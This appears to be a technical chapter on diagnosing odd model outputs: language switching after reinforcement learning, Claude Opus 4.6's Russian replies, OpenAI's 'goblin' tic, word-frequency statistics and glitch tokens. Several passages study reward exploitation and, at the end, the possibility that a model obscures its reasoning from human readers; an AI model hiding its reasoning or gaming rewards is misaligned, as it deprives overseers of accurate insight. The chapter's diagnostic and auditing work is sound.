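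A gap in ability does not always lead to collapse. Qwen-2.5-1.5B Instruct had an even larger gap, with 35% accuracy in Ukrainian and 74% in English, but its output on GSM8K was still 99.3% Ukrainian after the same training. Perhaps it rarely wrote a complete English trace for a Ukrainian problem, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce.

Harder training problems made collapse more likely. The same Qwen model's Korean share on GSM8K was 94.3% after 1,000 steps of training on the Korean translation. When Park and colleagues added harder problems and trained for 2,000 steps, the share fell to 14.5%. On Korean MATH500 it fell to 2.1%, while accuracy was 46.7%, compared with 25.7% for the model trained only on GSM8K. After 1,000 steps on the harder mixture, the Korean share on GSM8K was still 89%, so the longer run accounts for part of the difference.

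Adding DeepSeek-AI's consistency reward prevented the collapse but lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. In *Think Natively*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this loss with a stricter rule. Their M-Thinker models get a reward of −1 whenever the trace or the answer contains any language other than the prompt's, even if the answer is correct. If both are entirely in the prompt's language, a wrong answer gets 0 and a correct one gets 1 plus a bonus of up to 1, which depends on how closely the intermediate results match those in the model's own English solution. The bonus is meant to transfer the model's English reasoning ability to the prompt's language.

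They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on problems in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and tested it in those languages and five others. The soft reward in the table gives 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right language.

| Training | Right language | Correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 58.6% | 18.0% |
| Accuracy reward only | 18.2% | 65.4% | 12.3% |
| Soft language reward | 75.1% | 58.6% | 45.0% |
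| M-Thinker, one round | 96.9% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| M-Thinker, two rounds | 95.5% | 65.0% | 63.3% |

The final row shows M-Thinker after two rounds of training, while the accuracy-only row reflects one round, so the small accuracy gap between them is not a like-for-like comparison. After one round each, M-Thinker was 6.6 points less accurate. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version, it was still about 5 points behind after the second round. The results show that further training can recover the lost accuracy, but not that a model can be trained to keep to the right language without losing accuracy.

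The soft reward worked in most languages but left Korean at 0%. It gives 0.9 for a correct answer in English and 0.1 for a wrong one in Korean, so a model that reasons better in English can still get more reward by using English.

Zhang and colleagues checked the language of responses with langdetect, then had people read 20 responses per language. In the five training languages, langdetect passed 99.5% of the smaller model's responses on the full benchmark, but the readers found mixing in 31% of their sample. For the larger 7B model, langdetect passed 98.3% and the readers found mixing in 6%. Zhang and colleagues consider langdetect reliable enough to guide training, which seems reasonable for the larger model but doubtful for the smaller one. When a detector has served as the reward, a random sample of the traces it passed is worth reading.

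### Reading a trace in an unexpected language

A switch into English or Chinese usually suggests that the prompt was difficult or that the model is stronger in that language. It is only weak evidence of anything more unusual, such as an attempt to hide reasoning from the reader. The switched passage still needs translating, because a reviewer who skips it may miss the step where the answer went wrong.

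The form of a language switch helps identify its cause. In QwQ-32B-Preview's traces, Li and colleagues found short phrases, English technical terms, and stock expressions such as "Final Answer" in otherwise Chinese text. They also found complete switches when the model got stuck or detected an error, often on hard problems that it then failed to solve. The text just before a complete switch is therefore a good place to look for what the model could not do.

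A language that is neither the prompt's nor one of the model's strongest deserves more attention. The first step is to read the lines in question to rule out a detection error. If the language is really there, a foreign name or quotation in the prompt may have triggered it. If the prompt doesn't explain it, the next place to look is the training data.

Other traces for the same prompt show whether the language switch is isolated. Early in a collapse like the one Park and colleagues describe, the same prompt produces both English and Ukrainian traces, so a reader can compare their rewards. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the collapse, since it may be rising at the same time.

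## English prompts answered in other languages

When models answer in the wrong language, they usually answer in English. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B on ordinary questions in 15 languages. A response passed only if fastText assigned every line to the prompt's language. The pass rate was 99.5% for English prompts, compared with 8% for Hindi prompts and an average of 36.5% over all languages.

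Models rarely answer an English question in Russian, and one that does so repeatedly probably has a specific fault. Anthropic found such a fault in early versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 and traced it to a likely cause in the training data.

### A reply in Russian

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model in February, describes early versions that sometimes answered all-English prompts in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In the sample prompt, a person awake at 3 AM writes that they are drinking vodka while their mother sleeps in the next room, and that they feel like dying. The model answered in Russian. The fault was potentially serious because someone in distress may be unable to read such a reply.

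The team tested the obvious guess, that "vodka" triggered the switch, by examining the model's activations. These are the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. In this kind of language model, the activation at a word can reflect only that word and the text before it. The words "next" and "sitting" come before "vodka" in the prompt, so any sign of Russian there must have another source.

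An activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder both found such signs. The oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its output at "next" included the statement that "the text opens with Russian", and its output at "sitting" described broken English, probably translated from Russian. The sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of learned features, many of which match a recognizable concept. A feature for Russia, which raises the probability of words such as "Moscow", also became active at "next". Because the two tools work quite differently, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone.

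### Turning activations into text

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The examples were questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after a given point. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model would only hint at. It succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

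The oracle for Opus 4.6 wrote 256 tokens of free description for each activation, without being asked any questions. This helps when nobody knows what to look for. It also avoids leading questions, since an oracle asked whether the user seems Russian could just guess yes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how to train a free-form tool of this kind, called a natural language autoencoder. The February oracle was probably an early version of it, since the system card refers to a forthcoming account of the oracle's training and the paper discusses the same transcripts. The two documents should therefore not count as independent confirmations.

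The method uses three copies of the model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text. The third, the reconstructor, sees only that text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training goes as follows:

1. Another model summarizes many passages, guessing what a language model would be attending to at the end of each. The verbalizer and reconstructor first learn from these summaries.
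2. The verbalizer writes explanations of new activations.
3. The reconstructor predicts each activation from its explanation.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to a small error, while ordinary training teaches the reconstructor to reduce the error further.

The error is the squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ, ‖h − ĥ‖². Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but if one had only two, (0.6, 0.8), and its reconstruction was (0.8, 0.6), the error would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The team reports the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the average error from always guessing the mean activation. If those two errors were 0.08 and 0.40, the fraction would be 0.8. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

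The initial summaries and a KL penalty keep the explanations readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even though reconstruction improved.

### False statements in the explanations

This reward does not measure whether an explanation is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly, much as a nickname can identify a person it doesn't fit.

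False statements are common in these explanations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Depending on the model, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. In an example from one autoencoder in the paper, the source gave a performer's real name and the explanation gave several invented ones. Yet the released autoencoders' explanations contained a lot of usable information. A judge that saw only the explanation picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

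More training may not reduce unsupported or false claims. In three autoencoders that Lek and colleagues trained, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in theirs. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore looked for repeated themes when reading the explanations.

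In the Russian case, the statement "The text opens with Russian" is false, because the text opens with English. It is useful only as a hint that the model associated the prompt with Russian, and such a hint needs support from other methods.

Such hints can still help an investigation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a test in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation behind a model's odd behavior without seeing the model's training data. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3% without one.

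### Checks on the Russian hypothesis

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the sample prompt, and the model still answered in Russian. The word "vodka" was therefore not necessary for the switch, but the result doesn't show which words were responsible. To find them, a researcher could rewrite the other phrases one at a time and sample many replies to each version.

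The team also examined one transcript for each of the five languages. They produced an explanation for each token and searched the explanations for references to languages. In every transcript, references to the reply's language appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the tool simply tended to produce references to foreign languages, several languages should have appeared at similar rates.

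All five transcripts ended in a switch, however, so the search can't show how often the model inferred a foreign language but still answered in English. Running the search on similar prompts that received English replies would provide that comparison.

It is also possible that the model represented Russian early on without this causing the Russian reply. The paper tests this kind of causal link on a poem, in which Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers took the explanation at the end of the first line, changed the rabbit to a mouse, and ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, and about half the time the rhyme changed as intended. The paper doesn't report an equivalent test for the Russian reply, which would change "Russian" to "English" in the explanations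 and check whether the reply changed language.

### The mistranslated training examples

Even if the model correctly guesses the user's first language, that doesn't explain why it replies in that language. Many people write to chatbots in a second language and normally get an answer in the language they used. Something must have taught the model to answer in the language it inferred.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the language switching came from faulty examples in the SFT data, with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They later found training data matching this description. The system card, published three months earlier, had described the switching but not named a cause.

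Such examples could plausibly produce this behavior because translations retain traces of the original language. According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), earlier research found that even simple classifiers can reliably identify the source language of a translated text. Language models can also identify non-native speakers' first languages from their English. In Zhang and Salle's *Native Language Identification with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 did so correctly 91.7% of the time on a standard test.

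A model can reduce its training loss by using these traces. Suppose the faulty examples come equally from five languages. A model that ignores the traces does best by giving each language a probability of 0.2, for a loss of −log 0.2, or about 1.61, on the choice of language. A model that uses them to give the correct language a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. Training therefore favors looking for clues to the user's first language and replying in that language. An English speaker's message may later contain similar clues by chance.

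This explanation accounts for the variety of languages and for the early signs of which language each reply would use. A bug in the sampling software could also produce foreign text, but it would be unlikely to make the model represent the reply's language in advance.

### Whether the faulty data caused the switching

The team predicted an unusual kind of fault and then found it, which is good evidence. But a large training set is likely to contain many faults, and finding one doesn't establish that it caused a given behavior. The paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis, while Anthropic's summary says the data "caused this". Neither describes a retraining test or gives the number of faulty examples, so the cause is probable rather than demonstrated.

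Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change the language a model uses on other tasks. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on English mathematics problems with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then also answered unrelated prompts in Spanish. When half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%.

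In these experiments every training answer was in a foreign language, whereas the faulty examples for Opus 4.6 were presumably a small part of a much larger set. The prompts were also not translations, so the results don't show whether a model learns to choose its answer language from traces of the original language in the prompt.

A direct test would be to train two copies of the checkpoint from before SFT, one on the original data and one on data with the faulty examples repaired. If the explanation is right, the second copy should almost never answer English prompts in another language. A third copy, trained with only the Russian examples repaired, would be even more informative. It should rarely switch to Russian but still switch to Spanish.

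Tan and colleagues also describe a way to keep flawed examples without teaching the flaw. They added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, and the resulting model almost never answered in Spanish when tested without that instruction. Another way to test the cause would be to give each faulty example an instruction that names its response language.

### Searching for language mismatches

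A program can find these replies without access to activations. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026), which presents a method for keeping models in the intended language, measures mismatches by token, by line and by whole response. Counting non-Latin characters is enough to catch Russian, Chinese, Korean and Arabic replies to English prompts, but Spanish requires a language classifier. The whole-response label is a good starting point for finding complete switches, since a few quoted foreign words will rarely change it.

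Most mismatches found this way will have ordinary explanations, so the next step is to remove conversations in which:

- the user asked for a translation, language practice or a reply in another language;
- the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, specifies a language;
- the prompt contains a passage in another language;
- earlier messages were in another language.

Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, translated conversations into four languages but left the user's final message in English. GPT-5 replied in English 95.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 7.7% of the time. A script that compared the reply's language only with that of the last message would flag nearly all of Claude's replies, although continuing in the conversation's established language is a reasonable choice.

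Few innocent explanations other than detection errors remain after this filtering, but the number of outputs can still be large. Llama 3's 99.5% pass rate means one failure in 200 English prompts, or 5,000 in a million. It makes sense to count the outputs by language and read a few dozen from each, starting with the longest replies, where the classifier is least likely to be wrong.

The same script can check SFT data before training. It would flag any example with an English prompt and a Russian response, and a reader could quickly see whether the prompt had asked for Russian. This would probably have found the faulty examples with a tiny fraction of the compute used by a natural language autoencoder, which writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it explains. That is easier to see in hindsight, because the mismatched replies showed only that something was wrong, and the idea that mistranslated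 prompts were the cause came from the activation tools.

A team without such tools can get a similar hint by having the model write the user's next message. Anthropic used this technique elsewhere in the same audit to investigate misreported tool results. If the model writes that message in Russian after an all-English prompt, it has probably inferred that the user speaks Russian. Sampling the message before the model replies is important because a Russian reply would itself make a Russian follow-up more likely.

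## The word "goblin" in OpenAI's models

An overused word is harder to notice than a Russian reply to an English prompt, because each use of the word may be reasonable. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one example, in which several of the company's models increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked the team to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

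The 175% rise alarmed nobody. It meant 2.75 times as many uses, which is still very few if the word was rare to begin with, and OpenAI has not published how common it was. A few months later, staff and users noticed a much larger increase with GPT-5.4, and the company investigated again.

### Counting by personality

ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, each with its own system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality included instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension with its language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

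Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives a relative rate:

- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- All other traffic: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest (26.7 / 0.342). This calculation doesn't require the absolute rate. However, it counts mentions rather than responses, so a few responses that repeat the word many times could inflate the ratio.

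A ratio this large can guide an investigation, but it doesn't establish what caused the habit. People who choose a nerdy personality may talk more about fantasy games, and the system prompt encouraged whimsy. OpenAI thought the prompt explained part of the pattern. But the habit seemed to grow from one release to the next, so the team suspected that training models to follow personality instructions was amplifying it.

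### The reward that favored creatures

The team used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs to the same task that contained neither, and to check how the reward signals scored each group.

Suppose a model answers one task sixteen times and three of the answers mention goblins. If a style reward gives those three an average score of 0.8 and the other thirteen an average of 0.7, mentioning goblins has an uplift of 0.1 under that reward. If a separate reward for correctness gives both groups the same average, the correctness reward is unlikely to be why the model mentions goblins.

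The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. OpenAI found that it showed a positive uplift for the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. If the words had no connection with the score, about half of the datasets should show a positive uplift. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If the datasets are independent, chance alone would produce 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be stronger evidence.

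The comparison holds the task fixed, so a dataset full of fantasy stories could not produce this result by itself. The reward may still have favored playful writing in general, and answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a plain noun and scoring the answers again would show whether the reward favored the word itself. This matters for repairing the reward but makes little difference to whether the habit grows, because reinforcement learning makes the whole text of a high-scoring answer more likely, including words that added nothing to its score. Length can grow in a similar way when a learned reward favors long answers.

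The reward could only amplify a word the model already used occasionally. OpenAI's account doesn't explain why the playful answers contained goblins in the first place.

### Spread beyond the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned the creatures without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions with and without the prompt during training and found that both rose by nearly the same relative proportion. The company concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy training to the model's general behavior.

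Two rates that grow by the same factor can grow by very different amounts. Suppose the Nerdy rate is 78 times the other rate and both quadruple. If the Nerdy rate rises from 100 to 400 mentions per 10,000 responses, the other rises from about 1.3 to 5.1, which few readers would notice.

In ChatGPT itself, growth was less even across personalities. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports from OpenAI's chart that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures don't fit well with equal relative growth, but they come from finished models with different prompts and users. For example, a prompt that asks for efficiency may leave little room for metaphors.

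Tan and colleagues had stopped a model from learning to speak Spanish in general by including an instruction to speak Spanish in its training prompts. The Nerdy prompt asked for playfulness but not for goblins, which may be why it did not prevent the habit from spreading in the same way.

Fine-tuning data provided another route for the habit to spread. OpenAI describes a feedback loop:

1. A reward favors a playful style.
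2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word becomes more frequent in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as SFT data.
5. Training on them makes the model produce the word more readily.

If the SFT examples leave out the Nerdy prompt, the model learns the word as part of its ordinary style. Its next rollouts contain the word more often, and developers may use those as training data too.

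A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The search doesn't establish how much those examples contributed to the model's use of these words, and OpenAI doesn't report training a model without them. There is some indirect evidence that they contributed, because GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without it.

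### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4's traffic dropped. The drop could have happened without any change to the model. If the shares above still applied, bringing Nerdy traffic down to the rate of other traffic would by itself have cut mentions by about 66%.

OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored creature words and filtered out training data containing them. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, so these changes came too late for it. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately.

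OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex's prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction appears twice and prohibits mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. This can suppress the words, but it doesn't change what the model learned. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

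### Early tests by outsiders

The instruction led outsiders to run experiments before OpenAI explained the cause. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post, reports the results of giving short prompts to five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with each prompt run ten times per model. Asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time, while GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" five times. Asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the five models together mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 responses.

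The post presented this as evidence against an RLHF artifact, which would likely show up in responses to such prompts. It slightly favored the explanation that coding personas sometimes bring out the habit.

The first conclusion is hard to maintain because OpenAI reports finding a reward that favored the words. The second was closer to the truth, since the habit depended heavily on persona. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom OpenAI quotes in its post, had guessed that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that training exaggerated their preference. OpenAI's account supports the part about training, but OpenAI doesn't say whether human raters shaped the Nerdy reward.

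The tests could easily have missed the habit. They mostly asked for the name of a creature or a favorite word, but the models tended to use creatures as metaphors for other things. Ten responses are also too few to detect a rare word reliably. If a word appears in one response in 100, there is a 90% chance that none of ten responses will contain it. If it appears in one in 1,000, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 responses.

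Arena, a site where people compare models, had much more text to examine. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena's confirmation of the phenomenon, which included a chart of creature words in the site's own traffic across GPT models.

### Finding an overused word without a list

OpenAI counted "goblin" because a researcher had happened to notice it. A script can find such words without a predefined list by comparing how often every word appears in two checkpoints' responses to the same prompts. The main difficulty is choosing how to score the differences.

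*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared the vocabulary of Democrats and Republicans in US Senate speeches about abortion. Subtracting one party's word counts from the other's made "the", "of" and "and" look Republican, because Republicans had spoken more. Subtracting proportions corrected for this, but common words still dominated the list because their proportions vary most by chance. Deleting common words first would have removed "her", which almost certainly has political content in that debate.

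Ratios have the opposite weakness, since a word that goes from zero uses to one has an infinite ratio. Monroe and colleagues recommend methods that shrink estimates based on little data. A simple version for model outputs is:

1. Have both checkpoints answer the same n prompts once each.
2. For each word, count the responses that contain it, a from the old checkpoint and b from the new one.
3. Calculate the smoothed log-odds difference, d = log[(b + ½)/(n − b + ½)] − log[(a + ½)/(n − a + ½)].
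4. Divide d by its standard error s, where s² = 1/(b + ½) + 1/(n − b + ½) + 1/(a + ½) + 1/(n − a + ½). The result is a z-score.

The added halves keep d finite when a count is zero, and dividing by s lowers the score of words with few occurrences.

The script counts the responses that contain a word, rather than each use of it, because words cluster within documents, a tendency that *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic* (2026) calls burstiness. One story about a goblin may use the word forty times. Length can also distort the counts, because longer responses contain more different words. If the new checkpoint writes longer responses, the script should examine a fixed amount of text from each, such as the first 200 words.

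Here are invented counts for 100,000 prompts, with "goblin" rising by the same 175% that OpenAI measured:

| Word | Old responses | New responses | d | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| however | 12,000 | 12,150 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| goblin | 40 | 110 | 1.00 | 5.5 |
| raccoon | 12 | 34 | 1.02 | 3.1 |
| quasar | 0 | 3 | 1.95 | 1.3 |

For "goblin", d is log(110.5/99,890.5) − log(40.5/99,960.5), or 1.004, and s is 0.184, so z is about 5.5. Sorting by z puts "goblin" first, whereas sorting by the raw increase would put "however" first, and sorting by d would put "quasar" first based on only three responses.

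### Correcting for thousands of words

The usual threshold for a single test is a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm. A script that tests 50,000 words would produce about 2,500 false alarms at this threshold even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, in this case 0.05 / 50,000, or one in a million, which corresponds to a z-score of about 4.9. Only "goblin" passes this stricter threshold. "Raccoon" rose by nearly the same factor, but its counts are too small to be convincing.

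*Marked Pedagogies* (2026), which compared language models' feedback on the same essays under different descriptions of the student, kept the 1.96 threshold but required at least 30 occurrences. Those settings are reasonable for listing words to look into, since a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check. The stricter threshold is better for an automatic alert or a claim about a single word.

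Detecting a change in how often a model uses a rare word takes a lot of text. A rise of 175% passes the strict threshold only if the word appeared in about 33 of the old responses. If one response in 10,000 contained "goblin", each checkpoint would have to generate about 330,000 responses.

In very large samples, even small changes get high scores. With ten million responses per checkpoint and the same proportions, "however" would score about 10, although its use rose by only 1.25%. It therefore makes sense to also require a minimum change, such as a doubling.

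Another check is to repeat the comparison on different kinds of prompt. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) calculates each word's z-score separately on two benchmarks and ranks the word by the lower of its two scores. A word has to stand out on both benchmarks to rank highly, which removes many words specific to the subject of one benchmark.

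### Comparing with human text

Comparing two checkpoints will not reveal a word that both overuse equally, so a habit that began before the older checkpoint needs another comparison group. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) used human writing. Juzek gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language to continue, then compared 12 tokens of each continuation with 12 tokens of the human original, counting each word at most once per 12-token stretch.

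In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones. "Additionally" appeared in 421 of the model's continuations and none of the human ones. The method also found less familiar examples, such as "revitalize", which appeared in 44 of the model's continuations and none of the human ones. Verbs meaning "emphasize" ranked among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

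Researchers have linked the overuse of other words besides "goblin" to training on preferences. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes studies that connect the overuse of words such as "delve" to RLHF, including one on a Llama model. Comparing checkpoints from before and after RLHF would be a more direct way to look for the source than comparing a finished model with human text.

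Word counts will miss a habit that has no fixed vocabulary, such as praising every question in different terms. To look for such habits, another language model can read the same responses in pairs and propose differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that simple methods of this kind compete well with methods based on sparse autoencoders.

### Reading the examples

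The script produces a list of words to investigate. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* that frequency alone doesn't make a word a tic, because technical terms often need repeating. They define a tic as a recurring expression that is only weakly connected to what the situation requires, and someone has to read the responses to judge that connection.

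For each word near the top of the list, reading a few dozen responses from different prompts should be enough to start with. If the word looks out of place, the next step is to calculate its rate under each system prompt, personality or product, as OpenAI did. If training logs are available, investigators can then compare rewards within each task.

OpenAI looked for other creatures and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics too, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that deleted every training example mentioning any of these creatures would also have removed legitimate examples, such as sensible answers to questions about frogs.

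## Rare tokens and strange words

A model may answer nonsensically because the prompt contains a token that rarely appeared in its training data. It may also use familiar words such as "vantage" in its reasoning where they make no sense, a behavior that develops late in training. Both can look like gibberish, but they have different causes and need different checks.

### Tokens that hardly occurred in training

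The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front of it. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) describe finding it while grouping GPT tokens by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat the string, it answered "distribute".

They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and asked ChatGPT to repeat the few thousand that GPT-3 could not. ChatGPT failed on 374 of them. About 241 were fragments of ordinary words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". The other 133 or so produced much odder replies, including evasions, unrelated words and insults. When asked to repeat "StreamerBot", ChatGPT once replied, "You're a jerk."

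The likely cause is a mismatch between the model and its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a separate sample of text. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges neighboring pieces that often occur together. A username that appears thousands of times in the sample can end up as a single token. If the developers then train the model on text that leaves out the pages containing that username, the token's embedding stays close to its random starting values. The model receives only the token's number, not its letters, so it has almost no information about the token.

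Figures in *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) support this explanation. GPT-NeoX 20B and its tokenizer were trained on the same dataset, and only 10 of its tokens failed the paper's test. OLMo 7B uses nearly the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and more than 170 of its tokens failed.

### Finding them from the embeddings

Land and Bartolo's method needs access to the model's weights but not to its training data. At every training step, the model lowers the probability of tokens that would have been wrong. A token that never occurs is always wrong, so the output embeddings of all such tokens move in a similar direction. For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, the search goes as follows:

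1. Average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders that developers keep in reserve. Call the result u.
2. For every other token, with embedding e, calculate the cosine distance 1 − (e · u)/(‖e‖‖u‖).
3. Take the 2% of tokens with the smallest distances.
4. Give the model prompts that would lead it to repeat a normal token, and confirm each candidate whose probability stays below 1%.

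If each embedding had only two numbers, u might be (−0.6, −0.8). A token at (−0.3, −0.5) points in nearly the same direction and has a distance of about 0.005, so it is suspect. A token at (0.8, −0.6) has a distance of 1. For models with separate input embeddings, Land and Bartolo instead use the length of the input embedding, which tends to stay small if the token never occurs in training.

To check the shortcut on OLMo, they ran step 4 on all 49,575 eligible tokens and confirmed 191, compared with 175 when they tested only the closest 2%. Across the models they tested, the method typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

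### Glitch tokens in newer models

OpenAI apparently patched ChatGPT against the original examples within weeks of their discovery, but the problem persists. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of such tokens, usually called glitch tokens, in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Its own example is an error that is harder to notice than an insult. A model correctly described an icon library when the prompt said "fort awesome", but described a fort-building game when the prompt said "fortawesome", which is a single token.

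Tang and colleagues report that 11.86% of the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, consists of glitch tokens. They count a token as a glitch if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. A model can easily miscount the letters of a word it understands well, so this figure can't be compared directly with counts from stricter tests. By their test, Llama 3.1 8B has 22,026 glitch tokens, while Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size.

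The strings vary with the kind of model. *From Where Words Come* (2026) examined three coding models and found that 44% of the under-trained tokens in one of them, StarCoder2, were variable names or parts of them. The paper attributes this to the tokenizer overfitting to a few large code repositories. In the other two models, most under-trained tokens were words or characters in non-Latin scripts. Better tokenizers help. *MUTANT* (2025) lets the last tenth of the vocabulary include multi-word tokens, and reports far fewer under-trained tokens than with ordinary byte-pair encoding.

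Odd entries in a vocabulary can be over-represented in training rather than under-trained. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) makes this argument about clusters of ethically concerning words it found in the output weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

A search for rare words in the outputs will probably miss glitch tokens, because they appear in the prompts and a model hardly ever writes them. If an answer seems to concern something the user never mentioned, the next step is to check the prompt for any of the model's suspected glitch tokens, then give the model the same text split into different tokens. If the answer becomes normal, the token was the cause. Tang and colleagues turned this into a repair that replaces each glitch token with a tested sequence of normal tokens. It fixed an average of 85% of glitch tokens across ten models without breaking any normal ones.

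### Strange words after long reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, scattered the words "vantage", "disclaim" and "illusions" through its reasoning traces. All three are common English words, so a lack of training data can't explain this. One trace contains "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". The words have no apparent meaning in context, unlike the mentions of goblins in later OpenAI models, which usually worked as metaphors.

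The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, sets out six possible explanations, several of which could be true at once:

- New language: the words have acquired private meanings that let the model reason more efficiently.
- By-products of credit assignment: the words happened to occur in successful answers, and training reinforced them along with the useful reasoning.
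- Context refresh: a stretch of filler moves the model away from a line of thought that isn't working, much as a walk might help a person.
- Obfuscation: the model is hiding its reasoning from human readers.
- Drift: nothing holds the wording in place, so it changes at random, as a language does on an isolated island.
- Competing tendencies: two learned habits that work well separately become active together and produce a jumble.

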